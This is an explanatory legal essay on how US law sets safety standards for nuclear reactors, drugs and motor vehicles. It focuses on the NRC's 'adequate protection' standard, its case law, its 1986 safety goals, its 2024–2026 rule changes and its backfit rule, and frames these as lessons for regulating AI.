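# Legal standards of sufficient safety for reactors, drugs and vehicles, and what they offer AI law

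## What a legal safety standard has to settle

A legal safety standard is the wording in a statute or rule that sets what must be true of a product, or what someone must show about it, before anyone may use or sell it. Legislators who want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose such wording, and US law already contains three well-developed examples. For nuclear reactors, the U.S. Code requires a license application to contain enough information for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that a plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". For drugs, it directs the government, in practice the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to refuse a product if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it has the effect its maker claims. For motor vehicles, it requires every standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration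 (NHTSA) writes to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms".

These phrases settle different things, so they can't simply be ranked from strict to lenient. "Adequate protection" is a level of safety. "Substantial evidence," in drug law, is a kind of proof that a drug works. Whether the drug is safe enough is a separate inquiry, and a drug proven effective beyond dispute could still be too toxic to sell. "Objective terms" describes a form of test that relies on instrument readings and leaves no room for opinion. A vehicle rule could be objective and still set a limit too lax to protect anyone.

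Lawyers usually cite the reactor standard in a longer form, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which specifies a degree of confidence as well as a level of safety. The license-application section of the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 statute that governs civilian nuclear power, does not contain the words "reasonable assurance". The full phrase appears in *42 USC 2239*, in a provision on hearings about whether a newly built plant meets the conditions for starting up.

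### Five questions

Before a regulator can apply a safety standard, someone has to answer five questions. Congress may answer them in the statute or leave some to the agency and the courts.

1. How safe, and compared with what? Adequate protection is an absolute level, though one short of zero risk. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against that drug's own benefits. A vehicle standard sets a measurement against a printed limit. A legislature could also pick a rival product as the yardstick, or a person doing the same job.

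2. Who must prove it? In drug law much hangs on one "or". The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show it to be unsafe, or if they "do not show that such drug is safe", so doubt counts against the applicant. Once a car is on sale, doubt favors the manufacturer, because NHTSA has to allege a violation of a particular statute, standard or regulation before it can act.

3. By what evidence? Congress named the evidence for a drug's effectiveness in the statute itself: investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. For reactors it left the choice to the regulator, and applicants must supply whatever technical information the NRC deems necessary.

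4. May cost count? The NRC must secure adequate protection whatever it costs. None of the seven grounds on which the FDA must refuse a drug mentions price. NHTSA, by contrast, has to consider whether a proposed standard is "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for the type of vehicle, although a Senate report that the court quoted in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* made safety "the overriding consideration".

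5. What follows if the product falls short? The NRC can deny, modify or revoke a license, and the FDA can refuse or withdraw an approval. A carmaker whose vehicles violate a standard must notify the owners and fix the fault, and may owe civil penalties.

### Licensing, premarket approval and self-certification

A company that wants to build or run a reactor must first file a license application under oath or affirmation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. The older route requires a construction permit before the company builds and an operating license afterward, which the U.S. Code allows only if the NRC finds that the plant matches the application, the Act and the agency's rules. The newer route dates from 1989. The NRC holds a public hearing and issues one combined license that lists inspections, tests and acceptance criteria. The company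 performs the tests, and the NRC must find that the plant meets the criteria before it may run. Either way the agency decides twice, once before construction and once before operation. TerraPower, a reactor developer, applied in March 2024 to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC cleared it for construction in March 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026), but the owner still needs an operating license, as the NRC noted in its announcement. The NRC may also examine an applicant's finances and character, and a license holder cannot transfer the license without the agency's consent.

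Drugs go through premarket approval, and the company again acts first, at two stages. Before testing a drug on people, it must send the FDA its safety data and trial design and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial if it sees an unreasonable risk to the participants. Before selling the drug, it must file an application with full reports of its investigations. The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing on whether it is approvable. The FDA must approve the drug unless one of the grounds for refusal listed in the statute applies. The approval covers the uses on the drug's label, because the statute ties both safety and effect to the conditions of use that the label recommends.

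Vehicle manufacturers, by contrast, certify their own products. The agency first writes standards for features such as braking and crash protection, of which more than 60 were in force in 2020, according to an NHTSA (2020) notice on its test procedures. The manufacturer then declares that its vehicles comply and fixes a certification label to each one, normally by the driver's door. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the United States has no "type approval", in which a government approves a model before sale. The decisive step is therefore the manufacturer's delivery of the certified car to a dealer. The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" that the certificate is true, but it need not run the government's test, and simulations or engineering analysis can be enough. The government checks later, usually by buying and testing new certified cars, under a program that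 NHTSA has run since 1968.

The difference matters most when a regulator does nothing. If the NRC or the FDA never acts on an application, the reactor stays idle and the drug stays off the market. If NHTSA never writes a standard for a new piece of equipment, the maker can sell it without certifying it, though it must still remedy a safety defect. When a technology is so new that nobody has worked out a test for it, licensing and premarket approval make the developer wait, while self-certification exposes the public to whatever risks the technology carries.

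### Statute, regulation, guidance and ruling

A statute is a law that Congress enacts and only Congress can amend. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers a statute gives it. In drug law, Congress defined substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but did not list the features of a well-controlled trial. The FDA listed them in a regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*. The regulation starts with the purpose of such a trial, which is to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect or biased observation.

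An agency can change a great deal by regulation while the statutory wording stays the same, as the NRC did in 2026. In October it finished a rule that sorts contested licensing hearings into three tracks and aims to complete most of them in about a year. The rule does not change the standards for obtaining a license, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A second rule changes what counts as evidence by letting applicants rely on safety authorizations that the Departments of Energy and War gave to earlier demonstration reactors. The NRC had also published a much larger proposal, 553 pages long, in July, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

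The statute still limits how far such changes can go. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. But the Atomic Energy Act requires that committee to review each application to build or operate a power reactor, so only Congress could abolish the review.

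Guidance is an agency's published advice on how to comply, or its reading of its own rules. Agencies can issue and replace it quickly. In 2016 NHTSA told Google, in a letter, that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car on which the agency was unable to run its tests, such as one with no steering wheel. In 2020 it withdrew that reading by a notice, without changing the standards. The drawback of guidance is weak enforcement. Congress provided in 2015 that NHTSA's safety guidelines bind neither the agency nor anyone else, and that the agency may bring an enforcement action over a departure from them only if the conduct also violates a statute, standard or regulation.

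When someone challenges an agency's regulation, courts settle what the statute means and can strike down a regulation that does not fit it. For example, in 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to require a system that warns drivers when a tire is "significantly under inflated", and the agency had to turn those words into numbers. Its 2002 rule let carmakers install either a system that detected a 25 percent loss of pressure in any of the four tires or one that detected a 30 percent loss in a single tire. NHTSA's own research indicated that systems of the second type would miss about half of the cases that mattered, and that the first option would save more lives and be more cost-effective. Three advocacy groups sued, and in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Mineta* (2003) the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the rule was both contrary to the statute and arbitrary, and ordered the agency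 to write another.

### Performance and design standards

A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve and lets the maker choose how to achieve it, while a design standard specifies the means. NHTSA's occupant protection rule is a performance standard. It limits the injury readings, such as chest compression, on a belted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at up to 35 miles per hour. A federal appeals court considered an early version in 1972, in a case between Chrysler and the Department of Transportation. According to the court's opinion on Justia, the rule did not specify airbags as the way to meet its injury limits. A few vehicle standards do specify equipment, including a sun visor and a brake pedal.

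A design standard, such as a rule that every car must have a brake pedal, is easy to check because an inspector only has to look for the part. But design standards become outdated, and a rule requiring a brake pedal is an obstacle for a car that no human drives. Performance standards allow new designs, but someone has to devise a test that gives the same result in every laboratory. NHTSA therefore distinguishes the performance limit, which every car must meet, from the test procedure, which describes how the agency will measure whether a car meets it.

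The two kinds are less distinct than they look, as the tire dispute shows. Neither of NHTSA's options named a technology. But most of the cheaper systems of the time inferred pressure from differences in wheel speed, and they could not detect a loss smaller than 30 percent or a similar loss in all four tires at once. Systems with a pressure sensor in each wheel could do both. Choosing between 25 percent in four tires and 30 percent in one therefore meant, in effect, choosing which hardware carmakers could use.

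### Two meanings of "substantial evidence"

The phrase "substantial evidence" has two unrelated legal meanings, and both appear in the same section of the drug statute. The first is the proof of effectiveness that a company must give the FDA, drawn from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The second is the test judges use when reviewing an agency's finding of fact, which stands if the record reasonably supports it. This second test applies across much of administrative law and is far easier to satisfy.

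Both senses of "substantial evidence" can appear in a single case. In *Unimed, Inc. v. Elliott Richardson*, a 1972 appeal over a drug for vertigo, the company objected that the FDA had rejected five of its studies as not adequate and well controlled. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether vertigo attacks are predictable enough to learn anything from comparing patients' attacks with and without the drug. The judges left that disagreement unresolved and asked whether substantial evidence, in the court-review sense, supported the FDA's finding that the studies were unhelpful. If it did, the company would lack substantial evidence in the drug-law sense and would have to lose.

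## The reactor standard: reasonable assurance of adequate protection

Congress did not define the level of safety it meant by "adequate protection" in section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers license applications. It also did not say how sure the regulator must be that a plant reaches that level, or how early in a project the regulator must decide. The question of timing reached the Supreme Court first, in a dispute over a reactor near Detroit.

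### Fermi 1 and the two safety findings

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder. Its neutrons moved much faster than those in an ordinary reactor, and some of them turned uranium-238 around the core into plutonium, so the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it used. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards issued a report that was "at best noncommittal" about the design's safety, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

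The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC existed, issued a provisional construction permit anyway in August 1956. Before the plant could run, the company had to submit a final hazards report showing reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public. Three labor unions, including the auto workers, intervened to oppose the permit. After long hearings, the AEC reaffirmed it in 1959, finding reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. It also conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material.

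The unions argued that the AEC had to make the full section 182(a) finding before construction began. If it waited, they said, the company would already have invested an enormous amount, and nobody could count on the AEC to ignore that when it decided whether the plant was safe. In 1960 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed that the full finding had to come first.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961, with two justices dissenting. The majority held that Section 182(a) requires a positive finding of adequate protection before a reactor operates, but that neither it nor the section on construction permits specifies what the AEC must find before a company builds one. The AEC had filled that gap with a regulation that let it issue a provisional permit when it had "information sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" about the general type of reactor, provided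 that the missing details would follow. The majority thought this sensible for a technology that was "fast-developing and fast-changing", since engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked insuperable beforehand. They also gave weight to the fact that the AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and that the congressional committee overseeing it had never suggested a change.

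"Reasonable assurance" therefore meant a different degree of confidence at each stage, and the AEC had said so in its decision. The majority answered the unions' fear about sunk costs by saying that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice Douglas, in dissent, doubted that this would hold in practice. Once millions had gone into a plant, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be the architect of a white elephant. He called the majority's reading "a light-hearted approach" to the most dangerous process people had ever conceived. The majority had the stronger argument about legal authority, but its only answer to his point about human behavior was a list of later safeguards: a public report by the advisory committee, another hearing, judicial review and a gradual increase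 in power.

Fermi 1 got its operating license and first ran in 1963. On October 5, 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. No dangerous release reached the public. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972. The plant had already passed the definitive safety review before the accident, so "adequate protection" could not have meant that accidents would not happen. TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, another sodium-cooled fast reactor, is now at the stage Fermi 1 reached in 1961.

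### Neither zero risk nor certainty

The 1961 ruling left open how much risk may remain when a plant gets its license. In *Nader v. Ray* (1973), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked a federal district court to shut down 20 operating reactors because of doubts about their emergency cooling systems. The court refused and wrote that the Act does not require perfect safety.

The D.C. Circuit discussed the standard more fully in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a challenge to the license for the Maine Yankee plant near Wiscasset, Maine. The two sides had agreed on most of the facts. The plant complied with the AEC's rules, and its normal emissions might carry some risk, though not a substantial one. A person standing at the site boundary for a whole year would receive about the same dose as on one round-trip flight between New York and Los Angeles. The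 opponents argued that because some risk remained, the AEC had to identify it and explain why it was acceptable, separately from checking the plant against the rules.

The judges disagreed. They wrote that neither technology nor public policy allowed a standard of absolute assurance, and that the AEC had already weighed the ordinary risks when it wrote its rules. It did not have to weigh them again for every plant unless someone produced evidence of a risk it had not considered in writing the rules. But compliance with the rules was not conclusive. An opponent could still try to show that special circumstances made the remaining risk unacceptable, and a separate environmental statute required the AEC to weigh each project's risks against its benefits. Chief Judge Bazelon concurred, but he did not want the court to endorse compliance as a sufficient basis for a safety finding whenever evidence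 of special risk was absent.

Bazelon's worry matters most for new designs. If compliance is enough until someone proves otherwise, opponents and agency staff must find any hazards the rule-writers missed, and they know less about the design than the applicant does.

The NRC still works this way. Frederick Brown, then director of its Office of New Reactors, set out the approach for his staff in *Expectations for New Reactor Reviews* (2018). Compliance with the applicable regulations is normally both necessary and sufficient for a finding of adequate protection. Staff should look out for unusual cases in which the rules fall short, but novelty alone doesn't justify a new requirement, which would take "a case-specific, demonstrably increased likelihood or consequence of failure". Brown described reasonable assurance as confidence based on a reasonable review.

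The NRC therefore applies the general standard mostly through detailed rules, and allows exceptions. This works well for the large water-cooled reactors for which it wrote most of those rules. The rules are less helpful for reactors they do not fit, so the NRC needs another way to judge whether those plants are safe enough.

### The 1986 safety goals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Recommendations from the presidential commission that investigated the accident led the NRC to state its safety philosophy openly. Its 1986 policy statement sets two qualitative goals, which *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) quotes in full. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than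 that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The NRC then put numbers on the goals by comparing the risk from a plant with risks that people already run:

- Prompt deaths. An average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than one tenth of one percent of the risk from all other accidents. In the 1980s accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year. One thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million a year (5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁷).
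- Cancer deaths. The risk of fatal cancer from a plant's operation should not exceed one tenth of one percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000 Americans a year, so the limit is 2 in a million a year (2 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶).

The NRC applies the prompt-death figure to people within about a mile of the plant, and the cancer figure to those within ten miles. If 10,000 people lived within that mile, the goal would correspond to an average of one prompt death in 200 years. If a million people lived within ten miles, the cancer goal would correspond to two cancer deaths a year, compared with about 2,000 from other causes.

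Engineers estimate such figures with probabilistic risk assessment, because nobody can check them by counting deaths. They list the ways an accident could begin, trace each one through the success or failure of every safety system, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore cooling in one of every five such cases. That sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years (1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/5). Engineers add the frequencies of all such sequences to get a total for the plant, then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would reach.

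These last steps are the hardest, so NRC staff developed benchmarks that stop earlier in the chain. For each reactor, the frequency of severe core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million a year, and the probability that the containment fails in a core-damage accident below 1 in 10. If 100 reactors only just met the core-damage benchmark, they would have one such accident a century on average.

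A rough calculation connects the benchmarks to the goals. If a plant damaged its core once in 10,000 years and its containment failed in a tenth of those accidents, it would have an accident involving both failures once in 100,000 years. The plant would meet the prompt-death goal if such an accident gave the average person nearby at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly (1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5 in 10 million).

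### Why the numbers do not define adequate protection

For almost forty years, the NRC has declined to declare that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets these goals. It most recently declined while writing Part 53, a set of licensing rules for reactors of any type.

Congress ordered that framework in 2019. The draft that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in 2023 would have required every applicant under Part 53 to show that its plant met the 1986 numbers. All four commissioners rejected the idea, for somewhat different reasons. Commissioner Caputo wanted to keep the numbers as a gauge of safety and cited a long line of NRC decisions against using them as a formal criterion, according to White, whose employer, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had urged the NRC to replace the requirement. Commissioner Crowell pointed out that the older licensing rules need no overall risk figure,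 because their many specific requirements together make the safety case. Chair Hanson thought that an exclusive metric could be "unnecessarily inflexible".

The goals are also too strict to work well as a legal minimum. The NRC stated in 1986 that a plant exceeding the one-tenth-of-one-percent figure would not necessarily impose a significant additional risk. It had set the figure low enough that living near a reactor would be of no special concern, so a plant could miss the goal and still be adequately safe.

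The benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that the core-damage figure could be much stricter than the health goals require for a microreactor. NRC staff derived the benchmarks from a large water-cooled reactor with a thermal output of 2,441 megawatts, and assumed an accident in which radioactive material bypassed the containment. A 5-megawatt microreactor contains several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so core damage there would threaten far fewer people.

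The final version of Part 53 lets each applicant propose its own overall measure of risk and a target for it, which the NRC must find acceptable. Members of the public criticized this on several grounds, and the NRC (2026) answered them in a volume of responses published in March. One commenter wanted an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. Another wanted the 1986 health goals in the rule because those goals put human health above efficiency. The company Hybrid Power Technologies objected that the agency was indirectly reintroducing the goals. The NRC replied that the goals are one acceptable option among several, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

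That position is defensible, but someone still has to choose a number. Under Part 53, an applicant has to propose a figure, and the NRC has to accept or reject it. White complained that the 2024 proposal contained little about the technical basis on which the NRC would decide. Developers will have trouble predicting the NRC's decisions until several applicants have gone through the process.

### The argument over an undefined standard

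The main argument for leaving "adequate protection" undefined is that knowledge of reactor safety grows. When Congress passed the Act in 1954, almost nobody had run a commercial reactor, and probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants was two decades away. Any number written into the statute would have been a guess, and Congress would have had to amend it after each major discovery. Because the standard was open, the regulator could tighten its rules after Three Mile Island without new legislation. In Brown's memo, the NRC's lawyers also concluded from the case law that what counts as reasonable assurance will change as the state of the art advances.

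The first objection came from industry, which wanted to know in advance what it had to build. In the early years the regulator judged each application largely on its own, which White calls "licensing by order". This gave applicants flexibility, but the criteria could change from one case to the next. In the 1970s, changing requirements forced companies to redesign reactors already under construction, and White cites a Congressional Budget Office report that named these changes as a major source of delay. As the rulebook grew, licensing became more predictable for conventional plants. But a novel reactor may need many exemptions from rules that do not fit it, and the Government Accountability Office warned in 2015 that this would make licensing more uncertain.

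Reviewers also tend to add demands when a standard is open. Much of Brown's memo seems intended to stop this. He reminded reviewers that the NRC's review manual is not a checklist, that some of its acceptance criteria go beyond the regulations, and that an applicant does not have to show a safety margin beyond the regulatory limit, because the limit already includes one. He probably wrote this because some reviewers had asked for more than the rules required.

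But the discretion that lets a regulator ask for more as its knowledge grows also lets it ask for less when its leadership or the president wants faster approvals, without any change to the statute. For most of the NRC's history, critics complained that it was too cautious. Since 2025, the more pressing possibility has been that it will relax its requirements.

### Changes since 2024

Two political decisions led to the current changes. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, but it did not change the words "adequate protection". In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The revised regulations must still comply with section 182(a).

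The agency has finished part of the work. The table gives the status of the main rules in early December 2026. The planned dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route for any type of reactor, built on risk assessment | Final, in effect since April 29, 2026 |
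| Mandatory hearings | More flexible procedure | Final, in effect since May 15, 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Three tracks with target schedules | Final, October 2026 |
| Earlier government authorizations | Applicants may rely on Energy and War Department reviews | Final, October 2026 |
| Advisory committee | Reviews limited to novel and safety-significant issues | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 |
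| Microreactors (Part 57) | Separate licensing route for low-risk reactors | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Drops "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Revises rules for nearly every stage of a plant's life | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

Part 53 is voluntary and was under way before the executive order, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes. Its main effect is on evidence. Under the older rules, a probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements a long list of specific requirements. Under Part 53, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it becomes central to deciding which equipment counts as safety-related and how the plant plans for emergencies and security. Once the plant is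 running, the operator does not have to show continuously that it meets the applicant's risk targets.

The hearing rules concern procedure. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) responds to both the ADVANCE Act and the executive order, and covers hearings that the agency must hold even when nobody contests a license. The rule on earlier government authorizations deals more with substance. It became final on October 22, according to Patel's *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026). The executive order calls for the NRC to focus on risks new to the commercial project and not revisit those the Energy or War Department has already addressed. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements, and must identify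 any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

This changes the "reasonable assurance" half of the standard more than the "adequate protection" half. The required level of safety stays the same, but the NRC's confidence that a reactor meets it rests partly on another department's review. The effect will depend on how closely NRC staff examine that review. The order also directed the agency to reduce the advisory committee to the minimum the statute requires. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the November rule as consistent with its mission, Newsroom America reported. Even so, the committee will spend less time on designs the NRC regards as familiar.

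The licensing proposal of July 2026 could also affect the level of safety, though its details are not settled. According to the NRC (2026), it would let plants choose newer risk-based methods of safety analysis, fit emergency planning zones to each design and concentrate on "credible, risk-significant scenarios". The chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". In reactor engineering, conservatism means assuming the worse value when the true one is uncertain. Some of it is surely excessive, but regulators also use it to allow for what they do not know. In September the NRC proposed further changes to licensing and oversight for both existing and new plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

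The radiation proposal raises the issue most clearly. For about 50 years NRC rules have combined fixed dose limits with a duty to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. That duty rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The executive order called both the model and the duty flawed. The proposal would keep the dose limits but replace the ALARA duty with specific protective measures, which would become stricter as workers' potential doses approached the limits, as McDermott explained in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). Part 53 already omits the term ALARA.

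Nieh defended the change to reporters at the proposal's launch by saying that designers are "trying to hit a moving target" when they decide how much shielding to install, because people disagree about what is reasonable (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). He has a point, although the same objection applies to "reasonable assurance", on which every license depends. The NRC concluded that a separate ALARA requirement can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. It told reporters that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and Nieh expects little change at existing plants.

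It is harder to say whether doses would rise at new plants. In the Maine Yankee case, the parties agreed that the plant's emissions appeared to be as low as practicably achievable, and that its design would cut the risk presumed at the permitted limits by more than 90 percent. A new plant that had to meet only the limits could expose its neighbors to considerably more radiation than Maine Yankee did and still comply.

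## The backfit rule: when a licensed reactor must be made safer

A reactor license lasts for decades, and engineers keep learning about reactor safety while the plant runs. If the NRC applied new requirements only to new plants, older ones would fall further behind every year, but if it required every improvement at every plant, owners could not predict what a license would end up costing. The NRC decides which new requirements to apply to existing plants under its backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. A backfit is a change to the design, equipment or procedures of an already licensed reactor that results from a new or reinterpreted NRC requirement. Disputes over the rule also produced the clearest answer in reactor law on when the NRC may consider cost.

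### Complaints from both sides

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the first backfit rule in 1970. Under the rule, the agency could order a change that gave "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety". A change that only brought a plant into line with its license or existing rules did not have to meet that test. The rule did not require the agency to consider cost or to look for plants that needed improving.

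Critics attacked the backfit rule for opposite reasons, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wrote in 1979 that the rule had not forced the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, the head of the NRC's task force on regulatory reform reported that the staff's backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and made plants harder to operate. He thought some might have reduced safety.

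Both complaints could be true at once, because an agency without a method can overlook an old plant that needs work and burden a newer one with changes of little value.

According to *Backfitting Guidelines*, an NRC staff report (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), the NRC first responded in November 1981 by setting up a committee of senior managers to review any new requirement that would affect more than one plant. In 1983 it asked for comments on draft rules written by its task force and the industry's trade association, and in September 1985 it issued a final rule. The new rule still required a substantial increase in protection, but now the increase also had to justify the cost. Staff had to support each proposal with a written analysis.

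The backfit rule addressed the industry's complaint much better than it addressed the Three Mile Island commission's, because staff now had to justify every change they wanted, while nobody had to justify leaving an old plant as it was.

### The 1987 ruling and its two tiers

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 rule in court. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act never allows the NRC to consider cost when deciding on a backfit. The NRC replied that it ignored cost when enforcing adequate protection and weighed it only for improvements beyond that level. The D.C. Circuit mostly agreed with the NRC about the Act but struck down the rule.

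The judges began with section 182(a), the source of the adequate protection standard, which mentions health and safety but not cost. Congress had told other agencies to compare costs with benefits as early as the Flood Control Act of 1936, so it knew how to ask for such a comparison. The record from 1974, when Congress created the NRC, also suggested that cost was not meant to be a factor. When a senator asked the Atomic Energy Commission's director of regulation whether cost ever prevented the newest safety devices from being installed, the director answered, "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money."

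Two earlier decisions supported this reading. In the Fermi 1 case, the Supreme Court had reasoned that the regulator could not consider what a company had already spent on its plant. The D.C. Circuit admitted that this was narrower than the principle it wanted to establish. The Atomic Energy Commission had gone further in the Maine Yankee licensing case in 1973. It wrote that a plant "is no safer because it is needed" and refused to weigh a plant's benefits against its risks.

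The court concluded that the NRC must ignore cost both when it defines adequate protection and when it applies that standard to a plant whose owner says it cannot afford to comply.

The judges then turned to section 161, which authorizes the NRC to make rules "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property". They reasoned that this power must extend beyond adequate protection, because section 182(a) already makes adequate protection compulsory. Since the NRC doesn't have to use the power, it can choose to use it only when the benefits exceed the costs.

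The Act therefore has two tiers. The NRC must require whatever is necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. It may also require more than that, and it may base that decision on cost.

The 1985 rule blurred the boundary between these tiers. It exempted backfits from the cost-benefit test if they were needed to prevent "undue risk", the NRC's other name for a failure of adequate protection, and one could read the exemption as following the Act. But in the explanation it published with the rule, the NRC said it did not intend to exempt "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk. Its lawyers confirmed in their brief that the test would apply whenever the agency set a new standard for undue risk. A plant therefore had to meet the existing standard whatever the cost, but cost could prevent the NRC from raising that standard. The court called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity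 and vagueness", suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose, and vacated all of it.

Judge Williams agreed that the NRC had to clarify the rule, but he thought the court should not have ruled on cost under section 182(a), because the NRC had not claimed any right to consider it there. He argued that cost ought to affect what counts as adequate if an energy shortage were so severe that doing without nuclear power would kill more people than a very expensive safety measure would save, though he conceded that this scenario looked remote. The majority's ban on counting "economic costs" might still let the NRC count deaths from a power shortage, but the majority also endorsed the Maine Yankee decision, which makes that doubtful.

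Williams was more persuasive in answering the UCS. Suppose engineers invent a device that is cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If cost could never count, the NRC would have to either require the device everywhere, perhaps forcing old plants to close, or require it nowhere, denying the new plants' neighbors a protection worth far more than its price. With two tiers, the NRC can require the device in new plants alone.

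### The 1988 rewrite

The NRC issued a new rule in June 1988 that kept most of the old structure but exempted from the cost test any action "defining or redefining" the level of protection that counts as adequate. The rule also required the NRC to order every backfit needed for adequate protection.

The UCS sued again. It wanted the rule to include "objective criteria" for distinguishing improvements required for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. It also argued that the cost-benefit analysis was biased toward cost and that the rule violated the public's right to participate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), but left the UCS free to challenge how the NRC applied it in future. The NRC had cleared up the ambiguities of the 1985 version, according to the legal reporter ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists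 v. NRC* (1989).

The UCS lost, but it had identified the weak point in the two-tier structure. Whether the NRC considers cost depends entirely on the tier in which it places an improvement, and the rule contains no test for choosing the tier.

### How the rule works today

The current text of *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, keeps the 1988 structure. NRC staff who want a change at a licensed plant must answer four questions.

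1. Is it a backfit? It is if it would alter the plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization, and if it results from a new or amended regulation or from a new staff interpretation. The requirement must also postdate a milestone for the plant, such as its construction permit or operating license. Optional measures don't count, and neither do requests for information, which have a separate and lighter test.

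2. Does an exception apply? There are three: the plant needs the change to comply with its license, NRC rules or its owner's written commitments; the change is necessary for adequate protection; or the NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate. Staff must document why they are invoking an exception, but in an emergency they can act first and write the explanation afterward.

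3. If no exception applies, what does the analysis show? Staff consider nine factors, where relevant, along with any other useful information:
   - the purpose of the change
   - the work the owner would have to do
   - the change in risk to the public from an accidental release
   - the effect on workers' radiation exposure
   - the cost of installation and upkeep, including lost operating time or construction delay
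   - the safety effect of making the plant more complex
   - the burden on the NRC's own resources
   - differences in the type, design or age of plants
   - whether the change is interim or final

4. Does the change pass both tests? It must bring a substantial increase in overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs at that plant. A cheap change that does little for safety fails, and so does a valuable one that costs too much.

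Even under the exceptions, the NRC may consider cost only when it has to prescribe one of several ways to reach adequate protection, and the method it picks must still achieve the required level. Ordinarily, the owner can choose among them.

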